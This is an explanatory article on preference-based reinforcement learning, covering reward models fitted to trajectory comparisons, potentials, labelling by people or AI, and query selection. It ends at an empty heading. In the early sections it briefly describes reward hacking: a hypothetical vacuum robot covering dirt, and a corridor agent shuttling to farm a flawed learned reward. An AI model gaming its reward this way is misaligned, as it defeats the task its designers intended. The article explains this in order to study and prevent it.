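# Learning reward and potential functions from comparisons of trajectories, labelled by people or by AI

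## What does it mean to learn from comparisons of trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment step by step and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually comes from a formula that a person writes or from the environment itself, like the score in a video game. Learning from comparisons doesn't need this formula. Someone looks at many pairs of stretches of the agent's behaviour and says which stretch in each pair is better. An algorithm fits a numerical function to the answers, and the agent trains with the help of that function. Researchers call the field preference-based reinforcement learning and have applied it mostly to simulated robots and video games. They have used it less often on real machines, but *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues,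 2025) describes using it to teach a 220-gram drone to fly continuous loops.

### A corridor with five cells

At each step, the agent is in a state and takes an action. The state includes everything about the agent's situation that affects what happens next. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an agent might move along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The state is the number of the agent's cell, and the actions are left and right. A wall blocks the move left from cell 0, so an agent that tries it stays in cell 0. The episode ends when the agent reaches cell 4.

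A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent visits and actions it takes in one run. For example, an agent that backtracks might visit cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. A segment is a continuous part of a trajectory, such as 1, 2, 3, and can be as short as a single state or image. Labellers usually see segments as video clips of a second or two.

A reward function assigns a number to each step. In the corridor, every move has a reward of −1. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory, which is −6 for the dithering run and −4 for the direct one. The sum within one segment is its partial return. Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes t steps from now by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the direct run would have a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44. The corridor has γ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

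The optimal value of a state, V∗(s), is the return that the best possible policy can expect from there on. From cell s the goal is 4 − s moves away, so V∗(s) = s − 4. The optimal advantage of an action is how much expected return it gains or loses against the best action available:

A∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV∗(s′) − V∗(s),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to (with an average over the possibilities if chance plays a part). Moving right from cell 2 gives −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. Moving left gives −1 − 3 + 2 = −2, one move wasted and another to undo it.

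| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Optimal advantage of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (end) |
| Optimal advantage of moving left | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | (end) |

The optimal advantage is never positive. Textbooks more often define an advantage relative to the agent's current policy, as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) does. That advantage is positive whenever an action is better than what the agent would do on average.

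Value and advantage are easy to confuse, but chess annotation separates them. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, points out that annotators mark positions with one set of symbols and moves with another. A move can get an exclamation mark because it is the only one that avoids immediate disaster, and still leave the player in a poor position. Its optimal advantage is zero, the highest possible, but the value of the position is still low.

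The same difference affects how labellers compare segments. The segments 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 2 each take two moves, so both have a partial return of −2, but the first ends two cells closer to the goal and the second ends where it began. Regret, the total expected return that a segment loses by departing from optimal actions, is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. A labeller who judges by partial return would call the pair a tie, while one who judges by regret would prefer the first.

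### Why ask for comparisons

The reward for the corridor is easy to write, but other tasks are harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward must be a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define a properly scrambled egg in those terms. A rough formula can lead to reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it covers the dirt up.

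Even a designer who foresees such tricks has to choose numerical rewards. Some events ought to count as infinitely bad, but the standard algorithms don't work with infinite penalties, and a task with several aims needs weights to trade them off. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. It is hard to justify −60 over −600, and the learned treatment policy may depend on the choice.

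The drone experiment measured how often a hand-written reward agreed with its designer's judgement. Merk and colleagues wrote a reward for the powerloop, a vertical circle, with three terms: speed along the circle, distance from its plane, and a penalty for jerky commands. The designer then judged 1,000 pairs of simulated clips. Excluding ties, the designer preferred the clip with the higher reward 60.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Not all of the remaining 39% should count as failures of the reward.

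There was only one annotator, whose inconsistency may explain part of the disagreement with the written reward, and a viewer can hardly see the jerkiness that this reward penalises. A policy trained on the written reward also flew the loop on the real drone. A vertical figure of eight is stronger evidence for comparisons, because nobody wrote a reward for it and the drone learned it from one person's choices.

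A person could instead score each clip, but it is hard to keep scores consistent over hundreds of clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also tested how well each kind of answer worked for learning, using a program that could give either a clip's exact total reward or a comparison. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. Neither kind was consistently better on Atari games. In principle, a score carries more information than a choice between two clips, but Wirth and colleagues remark that it is not clear whether a person can convey the extra information reliably.

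A person can also teach an agent by demonstrating a task for it to imitate, but this fails when the person cannot do the task. Few people can steer a robot with dozens of joints and a body unlike their own. In swarm robotics, according to *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an expert can hardly demonstrate the target behaviour or design a reward for it, but can often still rank what the robots do. The method in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) also relies on good behaviour being easier to recognise than to produce. Zhang and colleagues compare the labeller to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without matching the athlete's skill. They cite experiments in which agents trained on people's ratings came to outplay the people who had rated them. The same reasoning applies to comparisons.

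Comparisons also have drawbacks. Watching two clips takes time and attention, and the answer compares whole segments, so it doesn't identify which step made the difference. Someone who prefers 1, 2, 3 to 2, 1, 2 has not said that the step left, from 2 to 1, was the problem. But the agent needs a signal at each step. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that fitting a function to whole segments and then using it step by step severely impairs the agent's ability to work out which actions deserve credit.

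### A reward model or a potential

An algorithm can use a set of comparisons to adjust the policy directly, to learn to predict which of two trajectories the labeller would prefer, or to fit a function that gives each state or step a number. Training can use such a function in two quite different ways.

A fitted model used as a reward model replaces the written reward. The agent has no other definition of the task, so any error in the model becomes an error in what the agent is trained to do. Suppose that labellers in the corridor liked clips that arrive at cell 3, and that the fitted model adds 3 for every arrival there to the usual reward of −1 per move. Stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 now gives a reward of 2, and stepping back gives −1. An agent can therefore gain 1 per round trip by moving between the two cells indefinitely. An agent that is better at maximising reward is more likely to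 do this and never reach cell 4.

A potential function, Φ(s), scores how promising a state is and supplements an existing task reward. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to that reward at every step. If the potential contains the same mistake, with Φ = 3 at cell 3 and 0 everywhere else, moving from cell 2 to cell 3 earns a bonus of 3, but moving back loses it. The round trip still gives a total reward of −2, and going straight to the goal is still best. The false score may slow learning, since the last move into cell 4 also loses the 3 and looks bad at first, but it does not change which policy is optimal. This holds for potentials in general, by a theorem from 1999.

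A good potential, however, can greatly reduce searching. With Φ(s) = s − 4, which is the optimal value, each move right has a total reward of −1 + 1 = 0 and each move left from cells 1 to 3 has −1 − 1 = −2. These totals are the optimal advantages in the table. The agent can tell a good move from a bad one immediately, whereas with the plain reward of −1 it would have to wait until the end of the run.

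Errors in a learned potential are safer than errors in a learned reward, but a potential is only useful if there is already a trustworthy task reward. When nobody can write such a reward, as with the egg, the learned function has to serve as the reward and define the task.

In practice, human labels tend to mix the two purposes. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The people who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues favoured any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers did better than a comparable agent trained on the score. The labellers had put guidance into what was formally a reward model. This helped in Enduro, but when a reward model includes a bonus for getting closer, nothing prevents the shuttling shown in the corridor example.

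### Who does the labelling

A labeller is the person or program that judges which of two segments is better. The first labellers were people. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of segments, taking three to five seconds per pair. Raters could also call two segments equally good or decline to compare them.

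A scripted labeller is a program that uses a known reward function to compute each segment's partial return and labels the segment with the higher return as preferred. Researchers use it to test methods because it needs no human labelling and because they can measure exactly how well the trained agent performs on the true reward. But it is convenient to learn from, because its labels are based on the same reward that researchers use to evaluate the agent, whereas a person may judge by something else. It can also be less informative than a person. For example, it would label any two corridor clips of equal length a tie.

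The third kind of labeller is an AI model. A language model is given descriptions of two segments, while a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, is given images from them. Either model then picks one segment based on a written description of the task. Unlike a scripted labeller, an AI labeller needs no reward function, but its accuracy is not guaranteed. Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference. For both people and AI models, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the reference is a known reward, another rater or a majority of raters.

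### From handwriting to neural networks

The statistics of comparison are much older than reinforcement learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to measure qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge shown the same two specimens on different days does not always give the same answer. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between specimens, since the more often one wins, the further apart the two must lie on the judge's scale. In the simplest version of his model, a specimen that wins 84% of the time lies about 1.4 units above the other, where a unit is the spread of the judge's impressions of a single specimen. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model, which works on the same principle as chess ratings and is now the usual choice for fitting rewards.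 In their model, the chance of preferring one item is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the difference between the two items' scores.

Several groups brought comparisons into reinforcement learning in 2011 and 2012. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot repeatedly demonstrated a candidate policy and an expert ranked it against others. The method was tested on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) built a formal framework that did not require a numerical reward. A numerical function ranks every pair, even those a labeller would not rank, whereas their framework allowed for pairs that nobody can rank, such as two medical treatments that are each better on a different aim. Wilson and colleagues (2012) used short clips instead of whole runs because they held that experts find short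 clips manageable. The clips in each comparison started from the same state and were usually ten steps long. A program that knew the target policy supplied the answers, so the clips were not tested with experts.

These early systems dealt with small problems or relied on hand-chosen features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and collected comparisons from people while the agent was still learning. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Showing people short clips helped save time. The experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had asked about whole trajectories, but less than ten times as much human time. For one Atari game, they estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage,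 compared with about $25 for computing. From about 2023 researchers also began to take labels from language models and VLMs, so the number of comparisons no longer had to depend on how much time people could spend labelling.

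## How is a reward function fitted to comparisons?

The usual method treats the reward model as a predictor of the labeller's choices. The model, typically a neural network, takes a state and an action and outputs a number. Adding these numbers over a segment gives an estimate of the segment's partial return. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the difference between two such sums, R₁ and R₂, into a probability:

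P(first segment preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

If the two segments have equal reward sums, the predicted probability that the labeller chooses the first is 0.5. If the sums are 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.881.

Fitting adjusts the network so that its predictions agree with the labels as closely as possible. The cross-entropy loss measures the disagreement. For a single pair, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127 if the labeller chose the first segment and −ln 0.119 = 2.127 if the labeller chose the second. Training lowers the average loss over all labelled pairs, and labels to which the model gave a low probability have more influence. In the example, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the two sums is proportional to 0.119 if the label agrees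 with the prediction and to 0.881 if it doesn't.

The scale of the fitted reward depends on how consistent the labellers are. If they choose one segment over another 88% of the time, the loss is lowest when the segments' summed rewards are about 2 apart. If they never contradict themselves, doubling every reward lowers the loss further, so the rewards would grow without limit unless the designer penalises large values. The zero point is arbitrary when the segments have the same length, because adding 5 to the reward of every step changes both sums equally and leaves the predictions the same.

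### Ties and careless answers

Labellers sometimes see no difference between two segments. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each segment and dropped pairs that the labeller could not judge. If the segments' reward sums are 3 and 1, the loss on a tie is the average of the two losses above, 1.127. The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the sums are equal, so training on ties pushes the sums closer together.

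The Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), written about language models, describes two older extensions that do. Rao and Kupper's 1967 version calculates the probability of preferring each segment by taking its sum minus the other's, subtracting a fixed margin, and applying the logistic function. The remaining probability goes to a tie. With a margin of 1, sums of 3 and 1 give a 73% chance of preferring the first segment, 5% for the second and 22% for a tie.

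When raters are forced to choose, the data don't show which pairs they saw as equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if raters pick at random when they see no difference, the fitted model misjudges how strongly they prefer one item to another. In the example, the first segment would win 84% of forced choices, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would put the segments' reward sums 1.67 apart instead of 2.

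People also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, a label that contradicts a difference of 10 gives a loss of 10, so one wrong key press can distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so no label can give a loss of more than about 3.

### The training loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model while the agent was learning, in a loop:

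1. The agent acts in its environment, at first at random, and the program cuts short clips from its trajectories.
2. The program chooses pairs of clips, favouring those on which its current reward models disagree, and a rater labels them.
3. The program fits three reward models, each to its own random resample of the labelled pairs. It holds back part of the data to check that the models don't merely memorise the labels.
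4. It rescales the three outputs, averages them, and normalises the result to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Since comparisons leave the zero point open, this choice costs nothing and keeps the rewards in a range that the learning algorithm can handle.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the normalised reward, and the new policy supplies the next clips.

The agent kept acting while comparisons were labelled and the reward function was fitted to them, and the rate of labelling fell as training went on. Later labels still mattered, because a better agent reaches situations that a random one never does. In Pong, an agent trained only with labels collected at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

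They also removed other clues to the task. An agent can learn something about falling from episodes that end when the robot falls over, so they removed those endings. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a scripted labeller, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the fitted reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted labels to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, a simulated walking robot, where human labels worked clearly better. The instructions for Ant asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. These ratios are rough, because each result with human labels came from a single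 run and one of the authors labelled two of the tasks.

Seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 scripted labels, the agent matched or came close to the results of training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but it never reached that level in Space Invaders or Breakout. People gave 5,500 labels per game. Their labels produced better results than scripted ones in Enduro, but similar or slightly worse results in the other games, often about the same as with 40% fewer scripted labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human labels also did worse because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered some stages of training too densely.

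### Reusing old experience

The 2017 loop used experience wastefully because its learning algorithms were on-policy, meaning they learned from the current policy's behaviour and then discarded that data. Christiano and colleagues preferred on-policy algorithms because the reward kept changing. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times, but each stored step keeps the reward it received when the agent took it. After a few updates of the reward model, the buffer therefore contains rewards from several versions of the model.

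*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so the stored rewards stay up to date. An untrained agent moves at random, which gives a rater little basis for comparing two clips. In PEBBLE, the agent therefore first explores for 10,000 steps without any labels, earning a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips the rater sees then show a variety of movements.

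With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE matched the performance of the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A re-implementation of the 2017 method, given at least as many labels, performed worse than its own learning algorithm did when trained on the true reward. When Lee and colleagues added the two changes one at a time on a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone brought a large gain, and pretraining improved the result further.

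The authors also labelled clips themselves and taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Nobody measured the two backflips on a common scale, so the 18-fold difference is weak evidence about efficiency. Still, needing only 50 comparisons suggests that a person can teach a simple movement in one sitting.

### Which step deserves the credit?

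Labels constrain only the sums of the step rewards. Suppose the segment with a sum of 3 has two steps. Their rewards could be 1.5 and 1.5, 3 and 0, or 5 and −2. All three splits predict the labeller's choice with probability 0.881, so they have the same loss. Training on this one label doesn't favour any of them either, because each step counts equally in the sum. It raises the reward of every step in the preferred segment by the same amount, even if some of those steps were mistakes. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

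Comparing segments that share steps can help. Suppose the reward model for the corridor has a separate number for each cell and direction. The segments 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 2 both contain the move right from cell 1, so its reward cancels out, and the label gives information only about the difference in reward between moving right and moving left from cell 2. But a robot with continuous joint angles hardly ever repeats a step exactly, so its reward model has to rely on the network giving similar rewards to similar steps. The loss doesn't guarantee that the network will do this sensibly.

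Comparing single steps would remove the ambiguity, but each comparison gives much less information. Christiano and colleagues got worse results from single steps than from the same number of clips, as did Lee and colleagues. Another option is to also ask people why they preferred a clip, as in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward model learns to predict the reasons along with the choice.

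*Event2Reward* (2026) found that a network can rank trajectories accurately and still guide an agent poorly. Its network had one output for comparing whole robot trajectories and another for estimating progress at each step, and only the second guided the agent. The comparison output ranked the successful run above the failed one in about 96% of held-out pairs. Yet agents guided by this network had a mean score of 19.4% on four tasks (the area under the evaluation curve), against 36.7% when training used relations of progress instead of preferences. Although the two outputs shared most of the network, the accuracy of the rankings did not carry over to the step-by-step estimates. The gap may be smaller in a standard reward model, which ranks trajectories by the sum of their step rewards.

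Taranovic and colleagues tested more directly how much the mismatch between fitting on segments and scoring single steps matters. Their method, PAWS, both fits and scores whole segments. It uses the same loss but fits an advantage function instead of a reward, assuming that people judge by regret. It then weights each segment in the data by e^(A/λ), where A is the segment's summed advantage and λ controls how selective the method is. The policy learns by weighted imitation, raising the probability of every action in a segment according to that segment's weight. At λ = 1, a segment whose advantages sum to 3 gets 7.4 times the weight of one whose advantages sum to 1, regardless of how the advantages are divided among the steps.

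The tests used ten simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The table shows average success rates for two different numbers of comparisons. In the table, PAWS and the per-step version use the same type of network and differ only in whether the policy update weights segments or single steps. Preference Transformer is a reward model that reads a segment as a sequence.

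| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 46% | 57% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| Advantage function used per step | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |

The 11-point gap between PAWS and its per-step version is good evidence that the mismatch does harm. Taranovic and colleagues also trained the advantage function on 64-step segments and then updated the policy with shorter ones. The success rate fell steadily, from 78% with 64-step segments to 64% with 8-step segments. PAWS's lead over the best competing method is smaller than its lead over the per-step version, and it almost disappears with 50 comparisons.

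The data also suited PAWS because they came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect per-step weights to do better where good and bad actions mix within a segment, because PAWS imitates both equally. The labels came from an expert policy's action probabilities, which fit the advantage model closely. A small test with human labels also favoured PAWS, but less clearly. Ten people each labelled 50 pairs for two tasks, and PAWS opened the door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best competitor. On the button task, the difference was within the margin of error.

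### Learning a policy without a reward model

PAWS still fits a separate function before it trains the policy. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, showed how to leave that function out. They too assumed that labellers judge by regret, so that the optimal advantages of the steps take the place of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. They then used a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In this variant the optimal policy π∗ and the optimal advantage determine each other:

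A∗(s, a) = α log π∗(a | s),

where α is the weight of the bonus. Substituting the right-hand side for the advantage turns the formula into a statement about the policy alone. Training can adjust the policy directly until it predicts the labels.

Suppose that a policy in the corridor moves right with probability 0.9 in every cell, and that α = 1. Its actions in the segment 1, 2, 3 have a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and those in 2, 1, 2 have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The formula predicts that a labeller prefers the first segment with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9. If the labeller prefers it, training makes moving right from cell 2 more likely. The action probabilities in each cell must add up to one, so the arbitrary constant found in reward models cannot arise.

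Hejna and colleagues compared contrastive preference learning with a two-stage method that fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning on stored data. With 10,000 comparisons and direct readings of the robot's state, contrastive preference learning did better on five of six Meta-World tasks. With camera images and the same number of comparisons, the two methods performed about equally well, but contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. The labels came from estimates of regret, which matches the method's assumption.

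Results with human labels were mixed. With a few hundred or fewer comparisons per task, contrastive learning scored 109 against 89 on one hopping-robot dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking-robot dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels did not follow regret, because a single person had produced them using fixed rules.

The method also needs many labels. In tests by Taranovic and colleagues, it reached 68% with 500 comparisons but only 43% with 50, which was worse than plain imitation. This is probably because, as Hejna and colleagues point out, many policies fit the labels equally well when data is limited, and some of them favour actions that never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues added a term to the loss that favours actions in the dataset, but it only selects among these policies and adds no information about the task.

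Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons, is the special case in which each segment has one step and both start from the same state. Researchers have since extended it to language agents that take many steps. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, describes a research agent trained on about 21,000 pairs of whole trajectories scored by a language model. The credit-assignment problem returns here because the loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the steps. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) calls the resulting supervision coarse. For agents that operate a phone, *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes giving more weight to the steps that reflect a user's privacy preferences, which helps if someone can identify those steps in advance.

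According to *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), DPO also needs pairs of full trajectories from the same starting state, in an environment without randomness. The paper's own method accepts arbitrary segments and random environments. It collects several votes on each pair and applies the inverse logistic function to the vote shares, so a vote of 88% to 12% means a difference of about 2. The policy then shifts towards the better segment's actions in proportion to that difference. In simulated robot control and language-model training, the method beat others without reward models in most settings, and by more on longer tasks. It needs more labelling, because one vote cannot give a percentage and, with no reward model to score new behaviour, each new batch of segments needs new votes.

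### When labellers disagree

Fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss treats disagreement between labellers as noise. If half of the labellers strongly prefer a fast gait and half strongly prefer a steady one, the best fit gives both gaits the same total reward, as if everyone had called them a tie. With a 60–40 split, the totals differ by 0.41, which looks like a faint preference even though every labeller has a strong one.

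*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the different criteria separate. Its reward model contains four sub-models (experts) and a router that takes a whole trajectory as input and assigns each expert a weight. The reward at each step is the weighted average of the experts' rewards. An extra term in the loss stops the router from putting all the weight on one expert, which otherwise happened early in training.

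In simulated walking and running, with labels from 100 people, PrefMoE scored 84.3 on average, against 77.4 for the same model with a single expert and 60.7 for a simple network that scores each step in isolation. The advantage over a single expert was negligible with labels from only 10 people and grew with the number of labellers, which is evidence that the gain isn't due to four experts having more parameters. PrefMoE was also more robust to bad labels. When an extra 30% of the labels were flipped, it kept 88% of its score, while the single-expert model kept 74%.

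The averages on five manipulation tasks were 74.6% and 73.4%, too close to tell apart. The single expert was ahead at opening a door, and the simple network did best at closing a window. Yuan and colleagues attribute the window result to agreement among the labellers, since there is little room to disagree about whether a window is closed.

The router's input includes the trajectory but not the labeller's identity. PrefMoE can therefore apply one standard to sprinting and another to recovering from a stumble, but it gives each trajectory a single score. If two people disagree about the same pair, it has to compromise between their labels, as any model with one score per trajectory does. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) instead fits a separate Bradley-Terry model for each user. This keeps the users' preferences separate, but each model has only one person's labels to learn from.

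Some sets of comparisons fit no reward function. Suppose three people rank behaviours A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three reward values can reproduce this cycle, and a Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled votes gives all three behaviours the same reward. An agent trained on that reward may settle on any of them, although a majority would prefer another.

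In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) drop the reward and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average in direct comparison. They prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, such a policy always exists and can choose its actions from the current state alone. Finding it exactly takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, as it does with an ordinary reward. If the agent can freely choose among the three behaviours A, B and C, the solution is to pick each equally often.

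## Which comparisons should be asked for, and how many are needed?

A labeller's time is limited, and many randomly chosen pairs waste it. Early in training, both clips may show a robot flailing on the floor, with neither better than the other. Later, one clip may show steady walking and the other a fall, but the reward model already predicts which one the labeller will prefer, so the label hardly changes the model. Other pairs differ too slightly for the labeller to see, so the label is close to random.

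The rules for choosing better pairs of trajectories start from several candidate reward functions that all fit the labels so far. A comparison is useful if the candidates predict different answers and the labeller can answer clearly.

### Choosing one pair

Suppose a robot carries plates, and three candidate rewards are equally likely. A favours speed, B favours short paths, and C favours keeping away from obstacles. A labeller compares two clips, one showing a fast, direct route past the edge of a table and the other a slow detour. The direct route scores higher under A and B, and the detour scores higher under C. If the labeller never makes mistakes, choosing the direct route eliminates C, and choosing the detour eliminates A and B. A pair that all three rewards rank the same way eliminates none of them.

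Real labellers do make mistakes, so an answer makes a candidate less likely without ruling it out. Let p be the probability, according to one candidate, that the labeller prefers the first clip, and let p̄ be the average of p over the candidates. The simplest rule, ensemble disagreement, picks the pair with the largest variance:

average of (p − p̄)².

Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017, with their three reward models as the candidates. They called it a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

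Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose pairs by volume removal. An answer multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. The total then falls below 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. It is 1 − p̄ if the labeller picks the first clip and p̄ if the labeller picks the second. The rule picks the pair for which the smaller of the two losses is largest:

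min(1 − p̄, p̄).

In simulated driving, this approach learned the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used expected information gain instead. This is the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward, and for a pair of clips it equals

H(p̄) − average of H(p),

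where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an answer, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The table applies the three rules to four pairs of clips.

| Pair of clips | p under A, B and C | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Identical clips | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
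| Slight difference | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Direct route or detour | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal always gives its highest score to a pair of identical clips. Either answer halves the weight of every candidate, which removes a lot of volume but leaves the candidates equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule works in practice only because the search usually stops at another pair that scores higher than its neighbours but not highest overall.

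Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the labeller's own uncertainty. For the last pair, the gain is 0.934 − 0.286 = 0.648 bits. The answer is hard to predict, but whichever candidate is right, the labeller would find the question easy. If the labeller picks the detour, the probability of C rises from 33% to 90%.

A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), tested both rules on people. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. Information gain led to significantly faster learning in two simulated tasks and on a physical robot. People also gave more wrong answers to the questions chosen by volume removal, and the difference was largest in the early questions.

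These rules choose one question at a time without planning ahead. For information gain, Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the questions come from a finite set, asking about three times as many questions as the best possible sequence is enough to get at least 95% of that sequence's information. They also derive a stopping rule, which sets a minimum information gain for each question and stops when no remaining question exceeds its minimum. With a minimum of 0.1 bits, the robot in the example would ask about the detour but not about the slight difference.

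### Batches and demonstrations

Finding the best single question can be slow. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that constructing questions one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per question, depending on the task, while choosing ten at once took about 3 seconds per question. Batches were faster partly because the method picked them from 500,000 ready-made pairs instead of constructing new trajectories. Batches also let several people label at the same time.

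The ten individually best questions make a poor batch, because they tend to be near copies of each other. One remedy, successive elimination, takes the two most similar questions, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until ten are left. Another uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, it scores two questions by

q₁²q₂²(1 − s²),

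where q₁ and q₂ are their information gains and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two questions with gains of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19. Replacing one of them with a question that has a gain of only 0.7 but a similarity of 0.1 raises the score to 0.49.

Biyik and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random reward functions for each of five simulated tasks. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks and successive elimination on the fifth. Simply taking the ten best questions was the worst or joint worst method on all five. The simulated users never made mistakes. Ten real users answered 150 questions per task, and the learned driving looked safe and sensible after about 70 questions.

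Starting with a demonstration can reduce the number of questions needed by narrowing down the candidate rewards. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls this method DemPref. It gives each candidate reward a starting probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the return the candidate assigns to the demonstration and β reflects how well the person can demonstrate. Comparisons then refine the estimate. With one demonstration, ten questions worked as well as 30 questions without one in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm.

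More demonstrations did not always help. On the arm, which is hard to steer, starting from three demonstrations worked worse than starting from one, but better than starting from none. Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a physical arm twice, once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons and once with five demonstrations and no comparisons. Significantly more people thought the robot trained with comparisons was better. They did not find that method easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

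### Choosing pairs while the agent learns

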